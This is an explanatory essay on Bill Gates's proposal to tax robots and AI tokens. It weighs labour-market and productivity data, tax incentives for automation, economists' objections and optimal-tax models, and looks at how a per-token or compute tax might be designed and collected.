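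Hiring is weak. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. One economist Rainey quotes thinks employers have run out of people to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. AI is also creating some jobs at the moment, since spending on it helped manufacturers add 13,000 workers that month, and the monthly total combines all of these effects.

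Productivity is a better test of whether machines are replacing people on a large scale. A company that replaces 5 percent of its staff with AI and keeps producing the same amount raises its output per hour by about 5 percent. Across American businesses outside farming, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is near the bottom of its range for the past two years. Rapid displacement throughout the economy should have produced a larger rise, though a few occupations could still have had heavy losses. A future increase would not prove displacement, because productivity also rises when AI helps people do more work in the same jobs.

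### Workers' share of national income

The share of income that goes to employees seems to support Gates most. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) attributes the number to the Commerce Department and says 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share at the same time, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

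A second official measure, which also counts an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour, is higher but has also fallen. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). In a speech, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, dated the start of the decline to 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Generative AI cannot explain a decline that began two decades before ChatGPT, though it could be speeding it up.

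Workers' share of income can also fall when nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. If an economy earns $100 and pays $50 of it to employees, and profits then rise by $2, the employees' share drops from 50 to 49 percent. Something like this happened in the second quarter, when corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, compared with $74.4 billion in the first. The AI boom may have contributed, since companies that sell chips and computing power earn large profits with relatively few staff. That would still concentrate income in the way Gates fears, but not because software had replaced clerks.

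### Factory closures and opioid deaths

Gates warns that job losses can harm whole communities, and says research suggests that factory closures contribute to opioid overdose deaths in some parts of the United States. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) is the study that best fits this remark.

They studied 112 counties with a lot of manufacturing, within commuting distance of a car assembly plant, from 1999 to 2016. A nearby plant closed during that time in 29 of the counties, while the plants near the other 83 stayed open. The researchers compared the change in overdose deaths among adults aged 18 to 65 in the two sets of counties. For example, if deaths rose by 12 per 100,000 where a plant closed and by 4 per 100,000 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the closure would be 8 per 100,000. The comparison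 removes national trends, such as a greater supply of opioids, as long as they affected both sets of counties equally.

Five years after a closure, opioid deaths were higher by 8.6 per 100,000 adults (95 percent confidence interval, 2.6 to 14.6). The researchers describe this as 85 percent above the expected rate, but the increase is about 72 percent of the rate they give for counties without a closure, 12 per 100,000. The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000.

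The evidence that closures caused these deaths is fairly strong. The two sets of counties had followed similar trends beforehand, and counties with less manufacturing showed a much smaller effect that could be chance. It is often unclear whether hard times lead to opioid use or opioid use keeps people out of work, and *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France* describes mixed findings on this. Here, drug use among local workers is unlikely to have closed the car plants, because the closures were unrelated to the plants' productivity. But the closures took place in only 10 local labour markets, and something else could have gone wrong there at the same time.

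The result probably applies only weakly to most office workers. A plant closure removes thousands of jobs from one place at once, often with little warning, and may end an industry that gave a town its identity. The fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, whatever its cause, is spread across the whole country, and a graduate who never gets an offer from a bank has not lost a career, a pension and a group of workmates. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*, which covers research on the overdose epidemic, finds a link between lack of work and opioid harm, especially among people without a degree. The number of deaths also depends on how easily people can get opioids, which varies by place and period.

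Clerical workers without degrees are a closer match. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few graduates, employment in more exposed and less exposed jobs has diverged for workers up to the age of 30. Experience therefore seems to protect workers in these occupations less than it protects graduates. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are among the exposed workers who don't need a degree. A small town that lost a large call centre would have much in common with one that lost a car plant.

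Gates asks readers to imagine such pressure on office and manual workers across the whole country at once. The car-plant study can't show whether each lost job would then do more harm, because it compares places that lost work with places that did not. It does suggest that the harm would take time to appear, since overdose deaths kept rising for five years after a plant closed. A government that waited for those deaths to show up in the statistics would be acting very late.

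## Does the tax system favour machines over workers?

US tax law favours machines, mainly because employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on machines. The immediate write-off for robots matters less than Gates suggests, since companies write off wages immediately too.

Gates concludes that the two rules together nudge employers "toward replacing people with machines", as quoted in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026). The computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejects most of Gates's proposals in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, but he would sign a robot tax "tomorrow" for the same reason.

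### What the law says

The employer's 7.65 percent consists of 6.2 percent for Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme, and 1.45 percent for Medicare, which mainly provides health insurance for older people. Employees pay the same rates from their wages. The Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026, according to *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates* from the IRS, the US tax agency. An employer therefore pays about 5.3 percent on a $300,000 salary, so payroll tax gives employers less incentive to automate highly paid work.

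A permanent rule lets businesses immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment they acquired after 19 January 2025 (IRS, 2026). Under the previous law, a company could have immediately deducted only 20 percent of the price of a robot bought in 2026, and none of the price of one bought from 2027 onwards (Congressional Research Service, *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, 2025).

Companies also deduct wages, and their share of payroll tax, in the year they pay them. A firm that buys $40,000 worth of AI tokens likewise deducts the bill as an ordinary business expense, and could still do so if Congress ended expensing. Gates's complaint about write-offs therefore applies to robots and computers that companies buy, but not to tokens.

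### A $40,000 worker and a $40,000 machine

Gates's $20-an-hour worker earns about $40,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work. Suppose a machine that does the same work also costs $40,000 a year, and the employer is a corporation that pays 21 percent tax on its profits.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or price | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65%) | $3,060 | $0 |
| Cost before the deduction | $43,060 | $40,000 |
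| Corporation tax saved (21%) | $9,043 | $8,400 |
| Final cost | $34,017 | $31,600 |

The worker costs $2,417 more, and the whole difference comes from payroll tax. Without it, both would cost $31,600.

The same principle applies to a robot that lasts several years. A company that buys a five-year robot for $200,000 deducts the full price when it pays at the start, just as it deducts wages when it pays them each year. If it had to spread the robot deduction evenly over five years, the delay would cost it about $3,800 at 5 percent interest. Payroll tax on the $40,000 worker over the same period, calculated the same way, would cost it about $11,000. Ending expensing would therefore offset about a third of the robot's advantage, but only by treating spending on robots worse than spending on wages.

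The tax advantage is also small next to the savings Gates expects from robots. His $10-an-hour robot would cost $20,000 a year, or $15,800 after the deduction, which is half what the worker would cost even without payroll tax. In this example, payroll tax changes the employer's choice only if the machine costs between $40,000 and $43,060 a year before the deduction.

### Who bears the payroll tax?

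Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes even this advantage in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. He agrees that the employer's payroll tax is the only significant difference left in a firm's choice between people and machines, but says economists generally assume that workers bear nearly all of it through lower pay. An employer willing to spend $40,000 would then offer a wage of $37,157, and payroll tax would bring the total to $40,000, the same as the cost of the machine.

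This adjustment has limits, because employers cannot cut pay below the legal minimum and some people would rather leave a job than accept less. Suppose a worker will not do a job for less than $28,000 after tax, and taxes of all kinds take 30 percent of what the employer spends. Hiring the worker would cost the employer $40,000, so it chooses a $35,000 machine, even though the worker would have accepted $7,000 less than the machine costs. Taxes that workers pay themselves can also lead employers to choose machines, so a fair comparison has to include them.

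The employer's share alone is a misleading measure of the tax on work. In Denmark, employers' contributions make up 0.7 percent of the cost of employing a single, childless worker on the average wage, compared with 26.7 percent in France, according to the OECD's *Overview* of taxes on wages in its 38 mostly rich member countries. But Danish workers pay so much income tax that the total tax on their work is 35.8 percent of labour costs, slightly above the OECD average. The US total was 30 percent in 2025, and employers paid about a quarter of it.

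### Effective tax rates on work and machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective tax rate on labour, which takes deductions into account, is 25.5 percent. By the same measure, the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law.

To measure the tax on labour, the economists added both halves of payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10 percent for people outside the top 5 percent of earners. They also counted part of the cost of benefits such as health insurance as a tax, because workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents. For machines, they calculated how much an investment must earn before tax to give investors the return they require after tax.

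The rate on machines has since fallen further. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts it at 3.3 percent for equipment that corporations buy and 1.8 percent for software. Before the 2025 tax law, the rates were 10.8 percent for equipment and 20.2 percent for off-the-shelf software. Equipment bought entirely with borrowed money is taxed at minus 21.2 percent, in effect a subsidy, because companies deduct the interest as well as the price.

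These rates are so low because of expensing, even though corporations pay 21 percent tax on their profits. Suppose a company buys a machine for $100 and receives $110 from it a year later, a return of 10 percent. Deducting the full price immediately saves $21 in tax, so the machine costs the company $79. A year later it pays 21 percent tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is 10 percent more than $79, so the tax has not reduced its return.

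Comparing 25 percent with 5 percent nevertheless exaggerates the difference in cost, because the two rates apply to different amounts. A 25 percent tax on labour takes $10,000 of the $40,000 an employer spends on a worker. The tax on a machine applies only to what investors earn beyond recovering their investment. Investors who want a 5 percent annual return after tax on a $200,000 robot need it to earn them $10,000 in the first year. A 25 percent tax would raise that by only about $3,300. Taxing robots and workers at the same rate would therefore still leave robots with an advantage.

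### Is capital really undertaxed?

Michel rejects the claim that capital is undertaxed. He cites a Treasury estimate that federal income and payroll taxes take an average of 17 percent of labour income, and work by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that generally puts average tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s percent. At the top of the income scale, Michel calculates, federal tax takes about 40 percent of both wages and corporate profits paid out to shareholders. He concludes that capital and labour face roughly similar tax burdens.

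Michel's figures for investment are average rates, while the 3.3 and 5 percent estimates are marginal rates, meaning the tax on an investment that is only just worth making. The two can differ widely. If the $100 machine brings in $150 instead of $110, the government takes 21 percent of the extra $40. A very profitable company can therefore pay a high average rate even if the next robot it considers buying would bear almost no tax. The marginal rate is the better guide to Gates's claim that tax encourages a company to buy another robot, while the average rate measures how much owners of capital contribute.

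Michel attributes the 5 percent estimate largely to mishandling the timing of deductions. But Acemoglu and colleagues' formula does include timing, and the Congressional Research Service gets similarly low rates with the same general approach. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, also criticises Acemoglu and colleagues' conclusions, but he agrees that immediate deduction cuts the marginal rate on a break-even investment to zero, which he thinks a good tax system should do.

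The 40 percent rate on profits applies only to shareholders who pay the top rate of personal tax on dividends or gains. Acemoglu and colleagues found that US households and the non-profit organisations serving them directly owned only 37 percent of corporate shares in 2018. They treated the rest as free of further tax because funds and tax-exempt accounts held those shares.

The two sides also disagree about what a fair system would look like. Michel wants to tax only unusually high returns on investment and exempt ordinary ones, because people have already paid tax on the wages they invest. Acemoglu and colleagues base their ideal rates on how strongly people respond to tax. They estimate that work and saving respond about equally, but that flaws in the job market already leave too few people employed, so their ideal rates are about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Acemoglu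 said in an interview for Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) that immediate write-offs create artificial incentives for "less-than-worthwhile automation".

Michel also denies that workers are losing out to capital. He puts their share of net income near its historical average of 69 percent, while the official measures described earlier show it at record lows. His measure leaves out taxes and depreciation, the loss in value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. If an economy earns $100, pays workers $55 and loses $10 to depreciation, workers receive 61 percent of what remains and owners get $35. If wages fall to $53 and depreciation rises to $14, workers receive 62 percent and owners get $33. Workers' share of total income has fallen, but owners have not gained. Michel's measure is better for judging whether owners have gained at workers' expense, but it doesn't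 show whether the tax system encourages firms to automate.

### Do write-offs cost jobs?

A tax break for machines can encourage automation without reducing employment, because firms may expand and hire. A study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, compared US counties where local industries benefited a lot from faster write-offs with counties where they benefited less. Employment rose by 2 percent and investment by 3.3 percent in the counties that benefited more, while wages did not change. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties, and the machines could do a narrower range of work than AI can. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that write-offs have mainly destroyed jobs.

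The 2025 law alone is also unlikely to have caused a rush to automate. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law's expensing rules cut the cost of using business assets by 2.3 percent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 percent.

### Less revenue when people need more help

Gates also argues that governments will collect less income tax if fewer people work, just as more people need retraining and financial support. He wants the money from a new tax to go to people who lose their jobs, people whose hours or wages fall, and communities with heavy losses.

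The federal government depends heavily on taxes on work. It collected $4,485 billion from October 2025 to July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Individual income tax provided 53 percent, social insurance taxes (mostly payroll tax) 34 percent, and corporation tax less than 7 percent. Taxes on work therefore provided at most 87 percent, and the true share is lower because people also pay income tax on investments and business profits. If two-thirds of income tax came from wages, the share would be about 69 percent.

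Suppose the $10-an-hour robot replaces the $40,000 worker, who finds no other job. The government loses $6,120 in payroll tax and, at an average rate of 10 percent, $4,000 in income tax. The employer saves $23,060 a year, and if it keeps all of that as profit, it pays $4,843 more in corporation tax. The government then recovers less than half of what it lost, not counting any tax on the robot maker and its staff. If competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices, it pays no extra corporation tax.

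Public spending also rises when people lose their jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that each person out of work cost the government an average of $4,900 a year between 2010 and 2016. Adding lost payroll and income tax brings the total to about $15,000 per displaced worker. If 10 million people earning $40,000 lost their jobs permanently, the annual cost would be about $150 billion, or 3 percent of the $5,235 billion the U.S. Treasury collected in fiscal year 2025. The loss would be larger for better-paid office workers, who pay more income tax. The government could absorb this cost, but it already had a deficit of $1,799 billion in the first ten months of fiscal 2026.

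Revenue from wages has not shrunk so far. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) reports that income and payroll tax receipts rose in the first eight months of the fiscal year. But corporation tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, over nine months, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

Corporation tax is bringing in less even though profits have reached a record share of national income. This matters for Michel's argument that a new tax on AI is unnecessary because existing taxes on profits and investment income already capture unusually large gains. The bigger write-offs probably explain part of the fall, and since expensing mostly postpones tax, some of the money should arrive later. But if companies spend more on chips and robots every year, new write-offs will keep offsetting the tax postponed by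 earlier ones, possibly in the years when displaced workers need the most help.

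## Where did the robot tax come from, and do economists' objections hold?

Gates first called for a robot tax in February 2017, in an interview Quartz published as *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. He said a person who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays tax on that income, so governments should tax a robot that does the same work "at a similar level". Morris (2017) reported in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* that the robot's owner or maker would pay. The money would help factory workers, drivers and cashiers retrain for health care, education and other fields that still needed people.

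Gates also wanted to slow automation. *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), a reply from the think tank ITIF, quotes his view that governments should be willing to "raise the tax level and even slow down the speed" of adoption. He preferred a tax to a ban, which he thought people might demand if they came to fear innovation more than they welcomed it.

Gates set no rate, but his comparison implies a high one. He mentioned both income tax and Social Security tax, according to The Washington Times (2017), and Fortune (2017) took him to mean everything the business and the worker would have paid. For a worker earning $50,000, both halves of payroll tax come to $7,650 a year, and income tax at an average rate of 10 percent adds $5,000, for a total of $63,250 over five years. If the robot cost $100,000 and lasted five years, the tax would be 63 percent of its price.

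The interview prompted Jane Kim, a member of San Francisco's governing board, to push for a robot tax there. The European Union had already considered taxing firms that use robots and decided against it.

### Summers's reply

Lawrence Summers, an economist and former US Treasury Secretary, answered Gates in March 2017 in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*. He agreed that job loss was a serious problem but rejected the tax for several reasons.

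He saw no logic in singling out robots. Word processors, mobile banking and airport kiosks that print boarding passes also save labour, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He doubted that any expert could distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that make them more productive, or that the US tax agency could administer the distinction.

This objection is strong. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, had the same difficulty when he helped the Census Bureau define "robot" for a survey of manufacturers. As he explains in Brookings' *Tax not the robots*, the final definition covered machines that weld or pack but left out driverless forklifts. A tax based on it would apply to a factory's robotic arm but not to a warehouse's driverless forklift, even though the forklift replaces a driver.

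Summers also argued that many machines improve products as well as cut costs. Self-driving cars will probably be safer, and robots help surgeons operate. Because competitors copy good ideas, inventors keep only a small part of the benefit, so he saw as much reason to subsidise such machines as to tax them. That is a good argument for supporting research. A government could support research and still tax the use of machines, though the tax would shrink the inventor's market.

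Summers considered his third argument perhaps the most fundamental. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax would stop anyone from building them. He preferred to let society enjoy the extra output and use taxes and transfers to protect displaced workers. Economists defend free trade in the same way, so he warned that a robot tax risked becoming "protectionism against progress".

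But the extra output appears only if the other 50 people find work, whether building more robots or doing something else. If they stay unemployed, the economy produces what it did before, and they have lost their incomes. Past automation gives Summers good grounds to expect new jobs, but Gates's whole argument is that there will be too few this time.

Summers also assumes that governments would compensate the losers. Trade is a discouraging precedent. Morris pointed out in 2017 that support for tariffs had already revived because many people believed leaders had shared the gains from globalisation unfairly.

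Finally, Summers warned that taxing technology would drive production abroad. That could happen with car makers, which could move their robots to Mexico, but not with construction and hospitality, the industries in which Gates expects robots to start competing with people by 2030.

### Robots that help workers

Seamans had objected even before Summers, arguing in *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed* that a tax would discourage investment, slow growth and, where robots complement workers, reduce hiring and hold back wages. In Japanese nursing homes, for instance, robots do some of the heaviest work, such as lifting patients out of bed, and fewer staff leave. Many Japanese prefectures subsidise these robots.

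Seamans's Brookings article adds studies from Canada, France and Spain, which all found that firms added workers after adopting robots. But they also found that rivals without robots cut jobs, sometimes by more than the adopters added. His claim that there is no evidence of robots directly replacing people therefore goes too far. One study he cites, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, examined whole local economies in the United States from 1990 to 2007. It found that each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers, and that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent (Dizikes, 2022, *Should we tax robots?*).

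The nursing home example is a good reason to exempt some robots, or to avoid a tax that depends on what counts as a robot. Seamans prefers a broader change to how the United States taxes capital and labour. He cites an estimate that ending the tax code's bias towards capital would raise employment by about 4 percent.

### What Gates changed between 2017 and 2026

Gates seemed calmer about jobs in 2023. In a blog post that July, he wrote that the future of AI was neither as grim nor as rosy as some people thought. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he left it to governments and businesses to avoid a repeat of the disruption that followed the decline of American manufacturing.

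Gates was more worried in his annual letter of January 2026, which Pringle (2026) reproduced in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*. He expected AI's effect on jobs to grow over the next five years, although he noted that cheaper software could increase demand for it. He suggested that society could shorten the working week or keep AI out of some areas, and he wanted governments to use 2026 to work out which policies would spread the wealth. He did not mention a tax on robots or AI.

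In August Gates proposed the tax again and extended it to AI tokens. This is the most important change, because he expects office workers to be among the first to lose their jobs, and software usually replaces them without a robot. Under the 2017 plan, an employer could have replaced an accounting clerk with a chatbot without owing the tax. Adding tokens also partly answers Summers's question about why Gates singled out robots. Etzioni supports a robot tax but objects to taxing tokens.

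The purpose of the tax has changed too. In 2017 Gates wanted the tax to provide time and money to move people into other jobs. Now that he expects many job losses to be permanent, he also wants it to keep people in the jobs they have.

Yet he has become less ambitious about the tax's size. He no longer compares it with what a worker would have paid, and says only that it would slow the move away from human labour "a little". He also wants to spare purely beneficial uses of AI, which again raises Summers's problem of telling good uses from bad ones. A hospital, for example, might use the same AI model to read scans and to replace its billing clerks.

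### Why economists call the tax inefficient

Gates concedes that his tax is "not optimally efficient in an economic sense". The phrase refers to production efficiency, which an economy has when it cannot make more of one thing without making less of another.

Suppose a bakery can make the same bread with $100 worth of machine time or $110 worth of labour. A 20 percent tax raises the cost of the machine time to $120, so the bakery hires a person instead. It now uses $110 worth of resources to make bread it could have made with $100 worth, and the economy has $10 less for everything else.

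In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that governments should tax what people earn and buy, but not the goods that firms use to make other goods, even if every other tax they can use does some damage. This result applies to robots because firms use them to make other goods.

As *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) explains, the proof depends on the strong assumption that the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates, even when they earn the same amount. It could then help the people whose work robots do without taxing the robots. Real governments tax income, and they usually cannot tell whether someone earns little because of a machine or because they choose to work short hours.

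Suppose one person does routine work for $20 an hour and earns $30,000 in 1,500 hours. Another has skills that robots make more valuable and earns $60 an hour. If the government pays a generous benefit to everyone who earns $30,000, the second person can qualify by working only 500 hours. To prevent this, the government has to keep the benefit small.

A robot tax eases the problem by narrowing the gap in pay. With fewer robots, the routine worker might earn $21 an hour and the skilled worker $58. The skilled worker would then need 543 hours to match the routine worker's income, so they would be less tempted to cut back and the government could be more generous. The tax also causes the waste shown in the bakery example, and it would have no benefit if robots didn't affect relative pay. The best tax balances the benefit against the waste.

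### How large should a robot tax be?

Rebelo and colleagues built a model of the US economy in which people choose routine or non-routine work before starting their careers and can never switch. Robots replace routine workers, help non-routine workers and get cheaper every decade. The table shows the best tax, as a share of a robot's price, if robot prices keep falling at their past pace or fall as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015. The pay ratio is the non-routine wage divided by the routine wage.

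| Decade starting | Tax, past pace | Pay ratio | Tax, computer pace | Pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.1% | 1.38 | 5.7% | 1.36 |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 1.52 | 0.2% | 2.79 |
| 2038 | 0.6% | 1.63 | 0.0% | 5.12 |

The tax falls to zero once workers who chose their occupation before 2018 have retired, because it exists to help people who can no longer change occupation. Younger people can respond to low routine wages by learning other work. The government in the model offers future routine workers less help so that fewer people choose routine work. A promise to limit that help would be hard to keep, because each new government would want to tax robots again to help older workers stuck in routine jobs.

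With fast progress, the tax almost disappears in the second decade, even as the pay gap widens dramatically. By then robots are so cheap that routine workers work fewer hours, so supporting their hourly pay helps them little. If robots did all the routine work, the best tax would be zero. The model is therefore weak support for a permanent tax in the future Gates fears. But it also assumes that people can always move into non-routine work, which he doubts.

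The benefits are also small. The robot tax is worth as much to society as a 0.21 percent rise in consumption. Older workers in routine jobs gain up to 2.2 percent, and workers of the same generations in non-routine jobs lose about as much.

Current law is fairly close to these rates. The Congressional Research Service estimates a 3.3 percent effective tax rate for equipment, which by the economists' formula equals a tax of about 1.2 percent of a robot's price. Raising that to 5.1 percent would add about $3,900 to the cost of a $100,000 robot. Congress could get roughly half of that increase by ending the immediate write-off, without creating a new tax or defining a robot. From 2028, ending the write-off would be more than enough to reach 2.2 percent.

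Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reached similar rates without modelling how robots do their work. They took Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how robots had changed pay at each level of the wage distribution, and calculated the tax that would best complement the income tax. An April 2022 draft put the tax between 3.8 and 6.4 percent. The published range is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes. On a $100,000 robot, that is at most $3,700, compared with $63,250 under the 2017 proposal. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

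A government that cannot reform its income tax has more reason to tax machines heavily. In one of Costinot and Werning's examples, the best policy ranges from an 11 percent subsidy to a 126 percent tax, depending on how much the government cares about the poor. But the gain from that policy is tiny compared with the gain from a better income tax.

In all these models, the tax sacrifices efficiency for equality. But *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) shows that a temporary tax can be worthwhile even if the government doesn't want to redistribute. Displaced workers take time to find new work, and many cannot borrow while they look. Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year and brings her an extra $12,000 next year. She comes out ahead if she can borrow, but she may lose her home if she cannot. Firms can wait for the gains, so they automate faster than is good for workers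 like her. Gates may therefore be wrong to accept that his tax is inefficient, at least while workers are changing jobs.

### Do these results apply to AI?

Costinot and Werning based their estimates on factory robots from before 2008, and those robots widened the gap between high and low pay. AI might narrow that gap because it competes with better-paid office workers.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, study that case. In their model, AI lowers office workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay, while traditional machines raise it. While office work remains more attractive, the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machines. Once AI has cut office pay so far that office workers consider manual jobs, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machines. A universal basic income, the same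 payment to everyone, does not change these conclusions.

It is unclear whether the United States is near that point. Unemployment among graduates is low, but young people's employment is shrinking in the occupations most exposed to AI while growing in the least exposed, which could be an early sign.

Under the model, AI and traditional machines should never be taxed together, whereas Gates wants to tax both tokens and robots. But the model leaves out robots that use AI to do manual work, which are the ones Gates is worried about. If AI came to replace both kinds of worker equally, neither group's pay would rise relative to the other's, so the argument about relative pay would no longer support a tax.

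Rebelo and colleagues' model does not support Gates's other reason for the tax, replacing lost revenue. In the model, automation raises total tax revenue because output grows and people keep working. The government could lose money if displaced workers never found another job, as in the earlier example of the $40,000 worker.

### Can a rich society afford "a little inefficiency"?

Gates replies that his critics ignore "the broader value of work for individuals and society". In the abridged essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he calls employment "a key source of dignity and social connection". He adds that rapid innovation will let society afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

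The first part is unfair to Summers, who wanted governments to take a more explicit role in ensuring full employment, if necessary by creating public jobs. But Gates is right that output is an incomplete measure. An employer who saves $5,000 a year by buying a robot does not count the harm to the worker's family and town. If that harm amounts to $8,000 a year, society is better off keeping the worker, even though output is lower. The overdose deaths that followed car-plant closures suggest that such harm can be severe.

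He is also right that a small tax would cost little. A 5 percent tax on a $100,000 robot deters only firms that expected to gain less than $5,000 from buying it. If expected gains are evenly spread, each of those firms loses $2,500 on average. A 50 percent tax deters firms that expected to gain up to $50,000, so ten times as many firms are deterred and their average loss is ten times as large. The total loss is 100 times as large.

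A small tax would save few jobs. Gates's $10-an-hour robot costs $20,000 a year, while the worker it replaces costs $43,060 including payroll tax. A 5 percent tax would add only $1,000 to the robot's cost. Even the tax he proposed in 2017, about $10,120 for this worker, would leave the robot nearly $13,000 cheaper. To save the job, the tax would have to more than double the robot's cost, which would cause far more than a little inefficiency.

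A small tax would not pay for much help either. It would raise $1,000 a year from this robot, while the displaced worker would cost the government about $15,000 in lost taxes and extra spending.

### Would wage subsidies or transfers work better?

A wage subsidy makes people cheaper to employ instead of making machines more expensive. Bruegel's *Taxing robots* (2017), a review of the debate by a Brussels think tank, suggests cutting payroll taxes, which weigh most heavily on low earners. Abolishing the employer's share would save $3,060 on the $40,000 worker. That would help her compete about as much as a 15 percent tax on the $20,000 robot, and nobody would have to define a robot or a token. Nursing homes could still buy machines that help their staff. A subsidy also fits the value Gates places on work, because people receive it only if they have a job.

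Saving the job in Gates's example would require a subsidy of $23,060 a year. The government would recover about $15,000 of this because the worker would still pay taxes and need less support, so the net cost would be about $8,000. But employers would also claim the subsidy for people they had no intention of replacing. If only one in ten subsidised jobs was at risk, the government would pay out $230,600 for each job it saved. Summers therefore wanted to target subsidies at groups with especially severe employment problems.

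Transfers let the company use the robot while giving part of the gain to the person who lost the job. The worker in the example took home about $32,900 a year, but the robot saves the employer $23,060. If she finds no other work, the saving cannot replace her pay, even if the government takes all of it and gives it to her. Summers's plan to compensate the losers out of the gains from automation would fail here unless she could earn about $10,000 elsewhere or the robot's maker also contributed.

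This changes as machines get cheaper. If the robot cost $5 an hour, using it would save $33,060, just enough to replace her take-home pay. Keeping her in the job would then require a subsidy of the same amount, or a tax that more than quadrupled the robot's cost. Taxes and wage subsidies are most useful while people and machines cost about the same. Once machines are much cheaper, transfers can protect incomes with less waste, but they cannot provide the dignity and company that Gates says people get from work.

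## How would a tax on AI tokens work, and could it be collected?

A government could collect a small tax on AI sales much like a sales tax. But a small tax would raise little money for displaced workers, and a large one would push customers towards AI that they run themselves or buy abroad.

Gates names no rate, and he does not say exactly what the government would tax or who would collect the money. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, shows how much this leaves open. His list, from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, runs from fees on the water data centres use to a tax on layoffs. Four designs come closest to what Gates describes:

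- a fixed sum per token, such as 50 cents per million
- a share of the price customers pay for tokens
- a share of an AI company's revenue, which also covers subscriptions and other sales that have no price per token
- a compute tax, which is a tax on the processing power that trains or runs AI

Suppose a company buys 500 million tokens at $2 per million, for a total of $1,000. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would come to $250, while a tax of 3 percent of the price would come to $30. The amount owed under a compute tax would depend on how efficiently the seller's chips produced the tokens.

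A government could charge a compute tax on chips, calculations or electricity. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and, by her estimate, raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity is easy to measure, but the tax would also fall on data centres that stream films or store email.

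### A fixed charge or a percentage?

The choice between a fixed charge per token and a percentage tax matters because token prices fall so quickly. In GeekWire, Oren Etzioni cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. A model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The table compares a fixed charge of 50 cents per million tokens with a 2 percent tax.

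| Price per million tokens | Fixed charge, as a share of the price | 2 percent tax, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2.5% | 40 cents |
| $2 | 25% | 4 cents |
| 7 cents | 714% | 0.14 cents |

A fixed charge that was barely noticeable in 2022 would have multiplied the price by eight within two years. It would also add the largest percentage to the price of the cheapest models, which a school or a farm advice service in a poor country is most likely to use.

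Etzioni has the opposite worry, that a percentage tax would tie the safety net to a number that falls every year while displacement rises. The tax on each token would fall with its price, but revenue depends on total spending. If the price halves and customers use three times as many tokens, spending and revenue both rise by half. If use doesn't grow enough to offset the lower price, revenue shrinks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one measure of token prices had dropped about 41 percent since March. Use would have had to grow by about 70 percent in those six months to keep revenue steady.

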